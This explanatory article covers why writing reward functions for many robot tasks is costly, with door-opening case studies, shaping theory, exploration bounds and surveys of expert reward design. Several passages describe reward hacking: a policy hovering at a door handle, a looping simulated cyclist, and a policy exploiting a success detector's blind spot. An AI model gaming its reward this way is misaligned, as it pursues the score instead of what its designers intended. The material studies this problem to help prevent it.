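# The cost of specifying rewards in multi-task reinforcement learning

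## What a reward function must do, and why many tasks need many of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error, guided by a number that measures how well it is doing. In robotics, the learner is a robot or a simulated copy of one, and the number comes from a reward function, a rule usually written by a person. Writing one can be slow. A household robot would have to do hundreds of different tasks, and some researchers have argued that the work of specifying a reward for each could hold the whole method back.

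### States, policies and returns

A *state* is the condition of a robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, and whether the door is shut. The robot takes an *action*, such as setting a speed for each joint. The world then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on the state, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. Real robots rarely have direct access to the state, so they must infer what their cameras and joint sensors don't measure. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) discuss this problem throughout *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot-learning projects.

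The policy should maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, so the quantity they work on is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E stands for an average over many attempts, and γ is a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.98, the value in one of the door-opening experiments below, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13% of its full value. Roy (2024) explains in the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this set-up is attractive because the person writing the reward only has to be able to rate solutions, and nobody has to know one in advance.

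In *multi-task reinforcement learning* a single policy trains on several tasks and receives the current task as an extra input. With n tasks, the aim is to maximise the average

(1/n) · [ J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + Jₙ(π) ]

where each J uses the reward function of its own task. The n reward functions are part of the problem statement, and the learning algorithm does not supply them. Their sizes matter too: a task whose rewards run ten times larger than the others' will dominate the average.

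*Meta-reinforcement learning* divides tasks into training tasks and test tasks. The robot practises on the training tasks, and researchers then measure how well it does on unfamiliar test tasks after only a little experience of each. This works only if the training tasks resemble the test tasks, which is a reason to want many training tasks. The test tasks normally need rewards too, since the robot adapts to a new task by trying different actions and seeing what reward they earn.

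### Sparse and dense rewards

For many robot tasks the natural reward is *sparse*, meaning it is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. If the task is to grasp a handle, a hand that stops a millimetre away gets the same 0 as one that never approaches it, so the robot has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by luck. A *dense* reward changes at most steps and so signals partial progress. *Reward shaping* means adding terms to a reward, such as a penalty on the remaining distance to the goal, to guide exploration towards success.

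Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, measured how much the dense terms help. On 29 simulated robot tasks, they trained some policies on the task reward alone, which was success or failure for manipulation and distance or speed for locomotion. They trained other policies on the dense rewards that the benchmarks' designers had engineered. When they scored all the policies by the task reward, those trained on it alone generally did worse than those trained on the dense rewards.

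Dense rewards can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores highly on the written reward without doing what its designer intended. If every moment near the door handle earns a point, the best policy may be to keep the hand there and never open the door. (A theorem from 1999 describes shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged, but the door reward below does not have that form.) A common workaround is to add the task reward to the dense reward and tune the weight between them. When Lee and colleagues tried such a mixture on their 29 tasks, it did slightly worse than the dense reward alone. They suggest this may be because the right weight differs too much from task to task. If so, anybody planning a hundred tasks might have to tune the weight separately for many of them.

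### Observable and learnable

A usable reward must be *observable*, meaning that the robot can compute it from its sensors. It must also be *learnable*, meaning that an existing algorithm can use it to find successful behavior in a feasible time.

Judging how well a task went is easy in a simulator, because the program already stores the position of every object. On a physical robot, it is a perception problem. Ibarz and colleagues point out that if a robot learns from camera images, its reward has to come from camera images too. That may require a hand-built vision system, which learning from images was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers often avoid this problem by adding extra sensors to the scene. They can also train a *success detector*, a classifier that judges from sensor data whether the robot completed the task, or a *reward model*, a network that outputs a reward, a success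 judgement or a progress score.

Some recent systems use a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images or video with text and answers in text, to judge the policy. The policy itself may be a *vision-language-action model*, which builds on a vision-language model to turn images and an instruction into movements.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines task specification as turning a person's description of a task into a measure of completion and progress. A sparse reward records only completion, but measuring progress is what lets an agent learn from a reward. The survey called doing this reliably for new tasks and environments an open problem. Roy adds that a reward should both let the robot learn quickly and lead to the behaviour its designer wanted, and that these two aims often conflict. Door opening illustrates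 these difficulties well because researchers have written many different rewards for it.

### Opening a door

The sparse version of the reward is 1 if the door stands open by at least 10 degrees and 0 if it doesn't, so only the door's angle has to be measured. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016) used the 10-degree threshold to count successes in simulation, and they attached an inertial measurement unit, a small orientation sensor, to the back of their physical door. The sparse reward is easy to measure but hard to learn from, because the latch on their simulated door opened only once the handle had turned about 60 degrees. An arm moving at random would have to find the handle, turn it most of the way down and pull before it received its first 1.

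Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*, worked close to this extreme. They put the sensor on the door handle and scored each attempt by how far its readings were from those of a properly opened door. That score is not strictly sparse, but it gives no information about success until the hand touches the handle. The reward had no term for approaching the handle, so they relied on human demonstrations instead, guiding the arm through the motion. They then set the random variation in the robot's movements so that it touched the handle in at least a tenth of its attempts. They also used new door positions at each round of training, and the final policy opened the door in 93.3% of 30 random positions.

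Gu and colleagues went without demonstrations and shaped the reward instead. In words, their formula is

reward = − c₁ · (distance from hand to handle) + c₂ · (progress of the handle and door towards "turned and open") − c₃ · (effort)

The c's are weights. The progress term compares the measured orientation with that of an open door, and an offset makes the term zero while the door is shut. Two robots learning in parallel took about 2.5 hours to learn a policy that opened the door in 20 out of 20 trials. The learning curve had a long flat stretch near a reward of zero, where the robots had learned to place the hook by the handle but not to pull. The reward was near zero there because both main terms, distance and progress, are zero when the hook is at the handle and the door is shut.

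The extra term makes the task learnable but requires another measurement, the position of the handle. On the physical robot, Gu and colleagues kept the door in one fixed place, so the handle's resting position never changed. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to find the handle first. Ibarz and colleagues consider this need for exact object positions perhaps the more important of two reasons why shaping is hard to extend to many manipulation tasks.

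The other reason is the weights. Some handles won't move from the angle at which the gripper first reaches them, so the robot has to back off, turn its hand and approach again. A distance term with too much weight can make that movement impossible to discover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that backing off means spending 20 steps at 10 cm from the handle, which lowers the total reward by 20 × 0.1 × c₁ = 2c₁. Suppose an open door then adds 0.5c₂ a step for 100 steps, or 50c₂, and ignore discounting, effort and the distance the hand covers while pulling. For a policy that always succeeds after backing off, doing so increases the total reward as long as c₁ is less than 25 times c₂. Early in training, though, perhaps one retreat in a hundred ends with an open door. Retreating then increases the reward on average only if 0.01 × 50c₂ is more than 2c₁, so c₁ has to be less than a quarter of c₂.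 If c₁ is between those limits, the reward favours opening the door, but the robot will still tend to learn to stay at the handle. Setting c₁ close to zero doesn't solve this, because then nothing draws the hand to the handle.

People do get such details wrong. Lee and colleagues gave twelve graduate students a short time to write a dense reward for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is the benchmark's engineered reward, policies trained on the students' rewards averaged 0.44 (after dropping the top and bottom quarters of runs). Two students had the sign of the distance term backwards, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Another set the penalty on movement to 1, where the benchmark has 7.5. With the same twelve rewards, the algorithm they were testing reached 0.94. It also trains a second policy, and puts more weight on the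 task reward whenever the main policy falls behind the second. A better algorithm can apparently make up for much of the harm from badly written rewards, provided that somebody can still measure success.

Reward functions for opening doors have not become shorter since 2016. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open real doors and walk through them using an ordinary colour camera. Their reward divides the task into six stages, from walking up to the door to passing through it, and has 33 weighted terms. One term rewards turning the handle in the opening stage, and another rewards letting it turn back in the next two stages. Many of the terms need quantities that are readily available only in a simulator, such as the exact position of the handle relative to each hand.

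The shaped reward was not enough on its own. The robot's first clumsy grasps brought collision penalties, and the policy "unlearned" grasping. The researchers solved this without changing the reward. They saved snapshots of the simulation as the robot entered each stage and restarted later attempts from them. With 100 snapshots, the robot reached every stage by roughly 1,700 rounds of training; without any, it made no real progress. They then trained a second, camera-only policy to imitate the first. It started with success rates of 50–70%, and further training on little more than a success signal and a few penalties for jerky movement raised these to 81–86%. The long reward got the robot to its first successes, after which a nearly sparse reward was enough.

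### From one reward to hundreds

A new task does not always need a new reward function. Gu and colleagues also trained their arm to reach for points in space, using a reward equal to the negative distance from hand to target, minus a penalty for effort. That formula works for any target point but not for doors. For picking up a hanging stick, they wrote a third formula, with terms for the distance from the grip to the stick, from each of three fingertips to the stick, and from the stick to its destination. The learning algorithms needed almost no retuning between tasks.

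*Beyond Imitation* (2026), on training vision-language-action models in simulation, still describes a separate reward for each simulated task. Its reward for opening a drawer has a reaching term, 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance from gripper to handle, and further terms for how far the drawer has opened and for finishing. The drawer code in *FOCUS* (2026) also rewards closeness to the handle, but uses 1/(1 + d²), squared, and doubled inside a threshold distance. At 10 cm from the handle, the first expression gives 0.54 of its maximum, while the second gives 0.98 before any doubling. The two teams used the same idea for the same kind of task, but their rewards have quite different slopes. *Beyond Imitation* also shows that the right reward can depend on the model being trained, since it uses dense rewards for OpenVLA and sparse ones for π0.5.

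Ibarz and colleagues wrote around 2021 that multi-task and meta-learning methods assume a collection of training tasks, but that specifying a reward for a single task is already a major challenge, "let alone for tens or hundreds of tasks". They expected that the effort of defining rewards "will continue to increase" as researchers add tasks, and that this could become a major barrier to using reinforcement learning in practice, though automatic and semi-automatic ways of obtaining rewards might reduce it. They based this view on experience with a handful of projects, acknowledged that their article contains many opinions, and gave no figures for hours spent on rewards.

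The claim can also mean two things. The first is that a hundred rewards take more work in total than one, which is close to a truism. The second is that this work is a serious limit, which is true only if the hundredth reward takes about as much work as the first, because nothing carries over from the earlier ones, and if that work is large compared with the rest of the project. Most of the relevant evidence is about the second reading.

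In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) argues that the primary challenge for robots that can do many things, such as a robot butler, is "how humans transfer their knowledge to robots", rather than learning algorithms or hardware. Ibarz and colleagues had listed specification as one obstacle among several, while Agrawal treats it as the main one and defines it more broadly, since people can pass on knowledge by demonstration or instruction as well as by reward. Agrawal offers this as a perspective on the field. The cabinet experiment, from a paper Agrawal co-wrote three years later, complicates the contrast between specification and algorithms a little, because a change of algorithm recovered most of what poor specification had lost.

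### Other limits on learning many tasks

A robot may fail to learn fifty tasks for reasons other than its rewards. Ibarz and colleagues name several obstacles that also get worse as the number of tasks grows.

Conflicting gradients are an optimisation problem. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust a network's weights to improve at a task, and two tasks that share a network can require opposite adjustments. The network can also learn some tasks faster than others. Both problems occur in supervised learning, but reinforcement learning makes them worse because the robot is still exploring while it learns. They are less severe for similar tasks than for very different ones.

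Someone or something also has to reset the environment after each attempt, and undoing a task can be as hard as doing it. A robot learning to screw a cap onto a bottle, for example, needs the cap off again before the next try. In two projects Ibarz and colleagues describe, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, people reset the environment by hand. Both projects stopped at fewer than 1,000 trials, when the people's backs began to hurt.

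Conditions also change during training. Wear on one gripper's fingers cut the success rate of a grasping policy by 5% within 800 grasps, and some walking policies stopped working after a few weeks because the robot's mechanics had changed.

Simulation helps separate these limits because a simulator can be reset without manual work and its parts do not wear out. Meta-World, a benchmark of fifty simulated tasks, also supplies the rewards. If one policy still cannot learn all the tasks, optimisation is the more likely cause, although a reward that works well for one task alone may combine badly with the others. On physical robots, all these problems occur together, so slow progress is weak evidence that rewards are hard to write unless the team reports where the time went.

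## Theory: what additional tasks cost in data and in specification

Mathematical models can separate the effort of gathering data from the effort of writing rewards. Most of the theorems below measure the number of attempts a learner needs for a task and treat the reward function as given. They show that shared experience can greatly reduce the data needed for additional tasks, but none of them measures the effort of writing the rewards.

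### Why sparse rewards are hard to find

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices succeeds. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts on average. At ten seconds an attempt, that is about four months of continuous robot time. Every failed attempt gets a reward of 0 and rules out just one sequence, so even trying each sequence only once would only halve the average.

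With a denser reward, each correct choice could earn a point and the attempt could end at the first mistake. Every failure would then reveal one correct choice, so the learner would succeed by its 21st attempt. But whoever writes that reward needs a way to recognise a correct choice at every step.

Better exploration can sometimes replace the denser reward. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of 20 positions, and at each position one of two actions moves it forward while the other sends it back to the start. If it acts at random, it needs about two million steps on average to reach the end. If it can tell the positions apart and tries actions it has not yet tried, it gets there after at most 20 mistakes, without any reward on the way. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nearly all standard algorithms used in practice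 explore more or less at random, although methods that seek out new states are provably far more efficient.

That efficiency depends on the number of states. The corridor has 21, but an arm with seven joints, each divided into 100 positions, has 10¹⁴, not counting the objects around it. In the worst case, even the best general-purpose exploration has to visit every state. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that this is why practitioners usually shape the reward instead of relying on such exploration.

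### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping never changes which policy is best:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and the *potential* Φ is a function that assigns a number to every state. A designer might make Φ higher near the door handle and higher still when the door is open.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof. Add up the shaping terms over T steps, with the usual discounting:

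[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the one in the second, and so on, leaving the first and last terms. If the attempt continues forever and Φ is bounded, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, this preserves the ordering of all policies, not just which one is best.

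A small example shows the difference from ordinary shaping. A hand starts at position A, two steps from a door handle, with position B in between. From the handle, one more step opens the door, earns 10 and ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is 0.98. A designer adds a naive bonus of 1 for every step that brings the hand closer to the handle. Opening the door directly then earns 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² × 10 = 11.6. Moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 1 on every other step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.98²) = 25.3, so the best policy under this reward never opens the door. In a 1998 experiment with a similar bonus for progress towards a goal, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in a loop.

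The bonus can be replaced with a potential of 1 at A, 2 at B, 3 at the handle and 0 once the attempt has ended. The step from A to B then earns 0.98 × 2 − 1 = 0.96, and the step back earns 0.98 × 1 − 2 = −1.02. The discounted sum of shaping rewards is exactly −1 for both the endless loop and the direct route.

| Behaviour, starting from A | Task reward alone | With the naive bonus | With the potential-based term |
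|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door directly | 9.6 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| Move between A and B for ever | 0 | 25.3 | −1.0 |

If the designer instead uses negative distance as the potential (−2, −1 and 0), each round of the loop earns about 0.08. This gives looping no advantage, because every policy that starts from A gains the same 2 points in total, including the one that opens the door.

This form also solves part of the weighting problem in the earlier door example, where a robot had to back away from a stiff handle and try again. There, the robot lost reward for every step its hand spent away from the handle. With a potential equal to −c₁ times the distance, the robot loses reward once when it backs off and regains the same amount when it returns, however long the hand stays away (ignoring discounting). The weight c₁ can still affect how fast the robot learns, but it no longer affects which policy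 is best.

The guarantee can fail when attempts stop after a fixed number of steps, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. At γ = 0.98 and 100 steps, a hand that stays where the potential is 10 receives 0.13 × 10 = 1.3 from that term, while a reward of 1 for opening the door at the last moment is worth only 0.13. Setting the potential to zero at the final step removes the incentive to stay there. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers only a fixed potential, whereas many current systems revise their guidance during training.

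Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential-based terms are the only added rewards that preserve the best policy whatever the environment's dynamics. Jenner and colleagues proved that this remains true even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that the robot can control which of the possible next states it reaches. There is also no easy way to convert an arbitrary reward into one that preserves the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a conversion method from 2015 that later researchers found could change it.

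### A useful potential is task knowledge

A constant potential doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it gives the learner no guidance. To speed up learning, the potential has to be higher in states closer to success, so somebody has to know which states those are.

Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that the ideal potential is the task's optimal value function, V*(s), which is the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. With Φ = V*, the best action in any state has an expected immediate reward of zero, and every other action has a negative expected reward. The learner can therefore recognise a mistake from the next reward, without waiting for the attempt to end. However, finding V* is about as hard as solving the task.

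Wiewiora makes the same point in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many algorithms estimate how much return each action will bring, and somebody has to choose the starting estimates. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose starting estimates already include the potential. Supplying a potential therefore amounts to supplying a first guess at the solution. How much the guess helps also depends on the other starting estimates and on the task reward. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shifting the whole potential up or down can make it more effective without changing the preferences it encodes.

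Zou and colleagues say that a human designer with many tasks can either write a different shaping function for each one or write a general function that takes the task into account, which is presumably harder. They instead learned the potential automatically by training on a collection of related tasks, and this sped up learning on new ones. This saves the designer some work, but the tasks have to share a state space and be similar enough for the potential to carry over. Each training task also needed its own reward function.

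Gupta and colleagues say that, despite the theorem, designers rarely use potential-based shaping. Designers mostly write heuristic terms that can change the best policy, as in the door rewards described earlier.

### How much data a good guess saves

Gupta and colleagues derived a bound on how much data a good estimate of the optimal value function saves. Their form of shaping uses this estimate, Ṽ, and a factor β such that the true value never exceeds βṼ, instead of adding a term to the reward. They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, to scale the bonus by Ṽ so that unpromising states attract less exploration. The modified version also caps the learner's own value estimates at βṼ.

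The cap can remove whole regions from the search. Suppose the cap limits one action's value to 3, while another action from the same state has a true value of 5. After enough tries, the learner's estimate for the first action falls below 5 and stays there, so the learner stops choosing it. It also stops visiting any state it could reach only through such actions.

The resulting theorem concerns *regret*, the total return that the learner loses over T attempts compared with the best policy. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is at most

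H · β · Ṽmax · √(S_remain · A · T)

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, Ṽmax is the largest value of Ṽ, A is the number of actions and S_remain is the number of states that the guess could not rule out. The other terms grow only logarithmically with T. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the learner starts in the middle and the goal lies on one side, so that a good guess rules out half the states. Average regret per attempt is proportional to √(S_remain/T), so half as many states means half as many attempts for the same average loss.

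In the simulated mazes, the saving was large when a corridor ran in two directions from the start, and much smaller when it ran in only one, since there was little to rule out. The cap usually helped more than the scaled bonus. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 made little difference, but a much larger β slowed learning. The researchers constructed Ṽ by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the simulations measure how much a good guess helps, but not the work of producing one.

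### One exploration, many tasks

Experience can also be shared between tasks, because a robot's physics does not change when its task does. Jin and colleagues developed *reward-free exploration* to use this. The learner first explores without any task reward and records what happens. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the records alone.

The method begins with temporary rewards, one for each combination of state and time step, which equal 1 when the learner is in that state at that time. An existing algorithm uses them to learn policies that reach every state except those that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability. Those states can be ignored because they contribute little to any return. The learner then gathers data by running the learned policies at random, and estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state. With those estimates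 it can plan for any reward.

Let S be the number of states and ε the acceptable loss of return. For one reward known in advance, the number of attempts needed is proportional to H²SA/ε², ignoring logarithms. Jin and colleagues proved that preparing for every possible reward takes at least H²S²A/ε² attempts, which is S times as many, and that H⁵S²A/ε² are enough, ignoring a smaller term. The same data can then be used for any number of rewards, including ones a designer writes after seeing the results of earlier ones. Learning N tasks separately takes N times as many attempts as learning one, so on these numbers preparing for every reward saves data only when N exceeds S. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Du, 2020) later gave an algorithm whose data needs barely depend on H when ε is relative to the total reward, but the factor S² remains.

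The cost is much lower if the number of tasks is fixed and moderate. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a learner that explores using only a bonus for rarely tried actions. Afterwards, it receives a noisy sample of each task's reward for every step on record. They proved that the number of attempts sufficient for N tasks is proportional to

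(log N + ι) · H⁵SA/ε²

where ι is the logarithm of a product of the other quantities. Take 1,000 states, 10 actions, 50 steps per attempt, an acceptable loss of 1 out of a maximum return of 50, and a 5% chance of failure. Then ι is about 49 if the unknown constant is 1. Going from one task to a hundred adds log 100, or 4.6, and so raises the bound by about 9%. Running the usual single-task version of the algorithm for each task would multiply the data by 100.

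With the same numbers, the bound itself exceeds 10¹⁴ attempts, while some of the physical projects in the previous section stopped before 1,000. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and only how it grows with N matters much in practice.

| Setting | What the learner receives | Attempts that suffice | Attempts that are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Its reward, during exploration | H²SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² |
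| Any number of tasks, reward-free | Full reward functions, after exploration | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
| N tasks, task-agnostic | Sampled rewards for the recorded steps, after exploration | log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² | log(N) · H²SA/ε² |

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the factor log N is unavoidable when the learner observes rewards as noisy samples. They constructed an environment in which the learner already knows the transition probabilities and its actions don't affect the next state. The learner only has to find out which actions earn the most reward in each task, and even that takes more data as tasks are added. Counting the unknowns gives some idea why. With S = 1,000 states and A = 10 actions, an environment has S²A = 10 million transition probabilities, while one task's reward consists of SA = 10,000 numbers. At 1,000 tasks, there are as many unknown rewards as unknown transition probabilities.

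### Cheap data, but a reward for every task

In both frameworks, N tasks still require N rewards. If each reward is a short program that can run on the records, applying it takes almost no effort once somebody has written it. If people have to judge the records, scoring 1,000 attempts on each of 100 tasks takes 100,000 judgements, even if each is only a yes or a no.

The records must also contain whatever a new reward measures. The theorems assume the learner can observe the full state. If a real robot explores a kitchen before anyone has put an orientation sensor on the door, a later reward for opening that door will have to be computed from camera images, or the robot will have to collect new data.

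Shared exploration could still make rewards easier to test, which is one part of specifying them. Part of Jin and colleagues' motivation was that designers often revise a reward many times, and an ordinary algorithm needs new data after each revision. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) repeats this argument. With good enough records, a designer could see the effect of a revised reward without running the robot again. Later rewards might then take less robot time than the first, though designing them might take just as much thought.

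### Tasks that no reward expresses

Every task discussed so far has had a correct reward function, and the difficulty was writing it or learning from it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no correct *Markov* reward function. Markov rewards, the standard kind, depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier.

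Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and uses its left or right hand in each. The task is to use a different hand in each room, and the state records only which room the robot is in. Let the rewards for using the left and right hands be x_L and x_R in the first room, and y_L and y_R in the second. The acceptable policies earn x_L + y_R and x_R + y_L, and the unacceptable ones earn x_L + y_L and x_R + y_R. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designer picks. Abel and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure, and a more natural one in which a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable.

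The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state includes which hand was used in the first room, the reward function can express the task by penalizing a second use of that hand. But the designer has to notice that memory is needed, and each remembered item makes the state space larger.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks even among randomly generated ones. Each random task was a set of acceptable policies in an environment that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Random sets of policies are a poor model of household chores, though. "The door is open by at least 10 degrees" describes a state, so a Markov reward expresses it easily. Requirements about order or consistency are more likely to cause the problem.

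Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It sets up inequalities that require every acceptable policy to earn more than the policies that differ from it by a single action. To use it, the designer has to list the acceptable policies and know the environment's transition probabilities.

Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. The number of reward functions needed can therefore exceed the number of tasks. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are in robotics.

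### Small errors in a reward, large errors in behaviour

Engineers who train a reward model instead of writing a reward function usually check it by measuring its error on test data, but a low test error does not guarantee a good policy.

If the learned reward is within e of the true reward for every state, action and step, then the estimated return of any policy over H steps is off by at most H × e. The policy with the highest estimated return is therefore at most 2 × H × e worse than the best policy. Zhang and colleagues use this guarantee in one of their proofs. With 50 steps and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 1 out of a possible 50.

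Test error, however, is an average over the test data. A success detector might misclassify only ten of 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.1%. In all ten, the gripper hides the edge of the door from the camera, and the detector classifies a shut door as open. A policy trained on this detector can learn to hold the gripper in exactly that place, earning the full learned reward at every step and a true return of 0. Training steers the robot towards whatever the detector overrates, so images that were rare in the test data become the only ones the detector receives.

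Collecting more varied data gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. The exploration method of Jin and colleagues ensures that no policy visits any reachable state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as it appears in the data. With the numbers used above, that factor is one million. In the worst case, a reward model with an average error of one millionth on the data could therefore have an error of 1 at every step of some policy. Real reward models may do much better, but a test score alone can't show that they do.

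A large error can also be harmless. The potential-based reward in the door example differs from the task reward by 3 on the final step but ranks all policies in the same order. To find out whether a learned reward is good enough, engineers have to train a policy on it and then measure success in some other way, and that measurement is part of specifying the task.

### What the theorems leave out

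Most of these results apply to environments with a finite list of states, each of which the learner can recognise when it returns. A bound proportional to S or S² is meaningless if each camera image counts as a state, because even a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends reward-free exploration to states described by linear features, and *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) extends it to more general classes of functions. Both still rely on assumptions about the environment and the functions that are hard to check for a neural network learning from a robot's camera.

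The larger omission is human labour. All the bounds above treat a reward function that took an afternoon to write the same as one that took a month, so we cannot use them to determine whether the hundredth reward takes as much work as the first. Experimental papers often leave this work out too. Roy observes that most research uses established benchmarks with predefined rewards (dense ones, in Meta-World's case), and that many reinforcement learning researchers have never had to specify a reward.

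## Surveys and observed sessions: how experts design rewards

Researchers who write their own rewards mostly work by trial and error. They write a reward function, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and change the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Twelve of the 24 had been working on a robotics task.

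Fifteen of the 24 had started at least partly from someone else's reward function. When training levelled off at a poor result, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings (some did both). Seven had found that a policy was exploiting a loophole in the reward. Booth and colleagues did not ask how long any of this took.

### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

A designer who adjusts a reward until one algorithm succeeds may end up with a reward that works only for that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if another reward does worse with the algorithm and settings used for tuning, but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

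They tested this in a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function here is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

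[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The measure of success is itself a reward function of this kind, [0, 0, 1, 1].

The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the rewards by the true measure. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor γ, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate (how far the algorithm moves its estimates at each update). One reward, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over 2,000 attempts at γ = 0.8, but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

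Changing the whole algorithm had similar effects. For 107 rewards that people had written, tau between pairs of four standard algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] worked well with DDQN, which estimates the value of each action, but almost never worked with A2C, which adjusts the policy directly.

These correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Averages over ten agents are noisy, which pulls tau towards zero. Changing γ can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so comparisons between different values of γ don't isolate the effect of the learner.

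Some rewards also carried over well. The best reward at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. In 1,000 further runs at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first there, though it fell behind at a higher learning rate. This reward is the true measure on a different scale, since it gives a fixed amount more for every step without hunger. The true measure itself was the best of the 107 handwritten rewards for both A2C and another algorithm, PPO. A reward that directly encodes the task may therefore transfer between algorithms better than a shaped reward, at least where the agent can find food by chance.

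### Thirty design sessions

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They defined an expert as someone who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most participants were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the others a 4 × 4 grid.

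Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone.

The researchers checked the submitted rewards by computing the best policy under each one directly, so the results didn't depend on a learning algorithm. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) were invalid, meaning that even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing.

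The researchers then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 participants (68%), a reward they had rejected clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. With DDQN, a reward that one participant rejected reached about 138,000 steps without hunger, while the one they submitted reached about 1,000.

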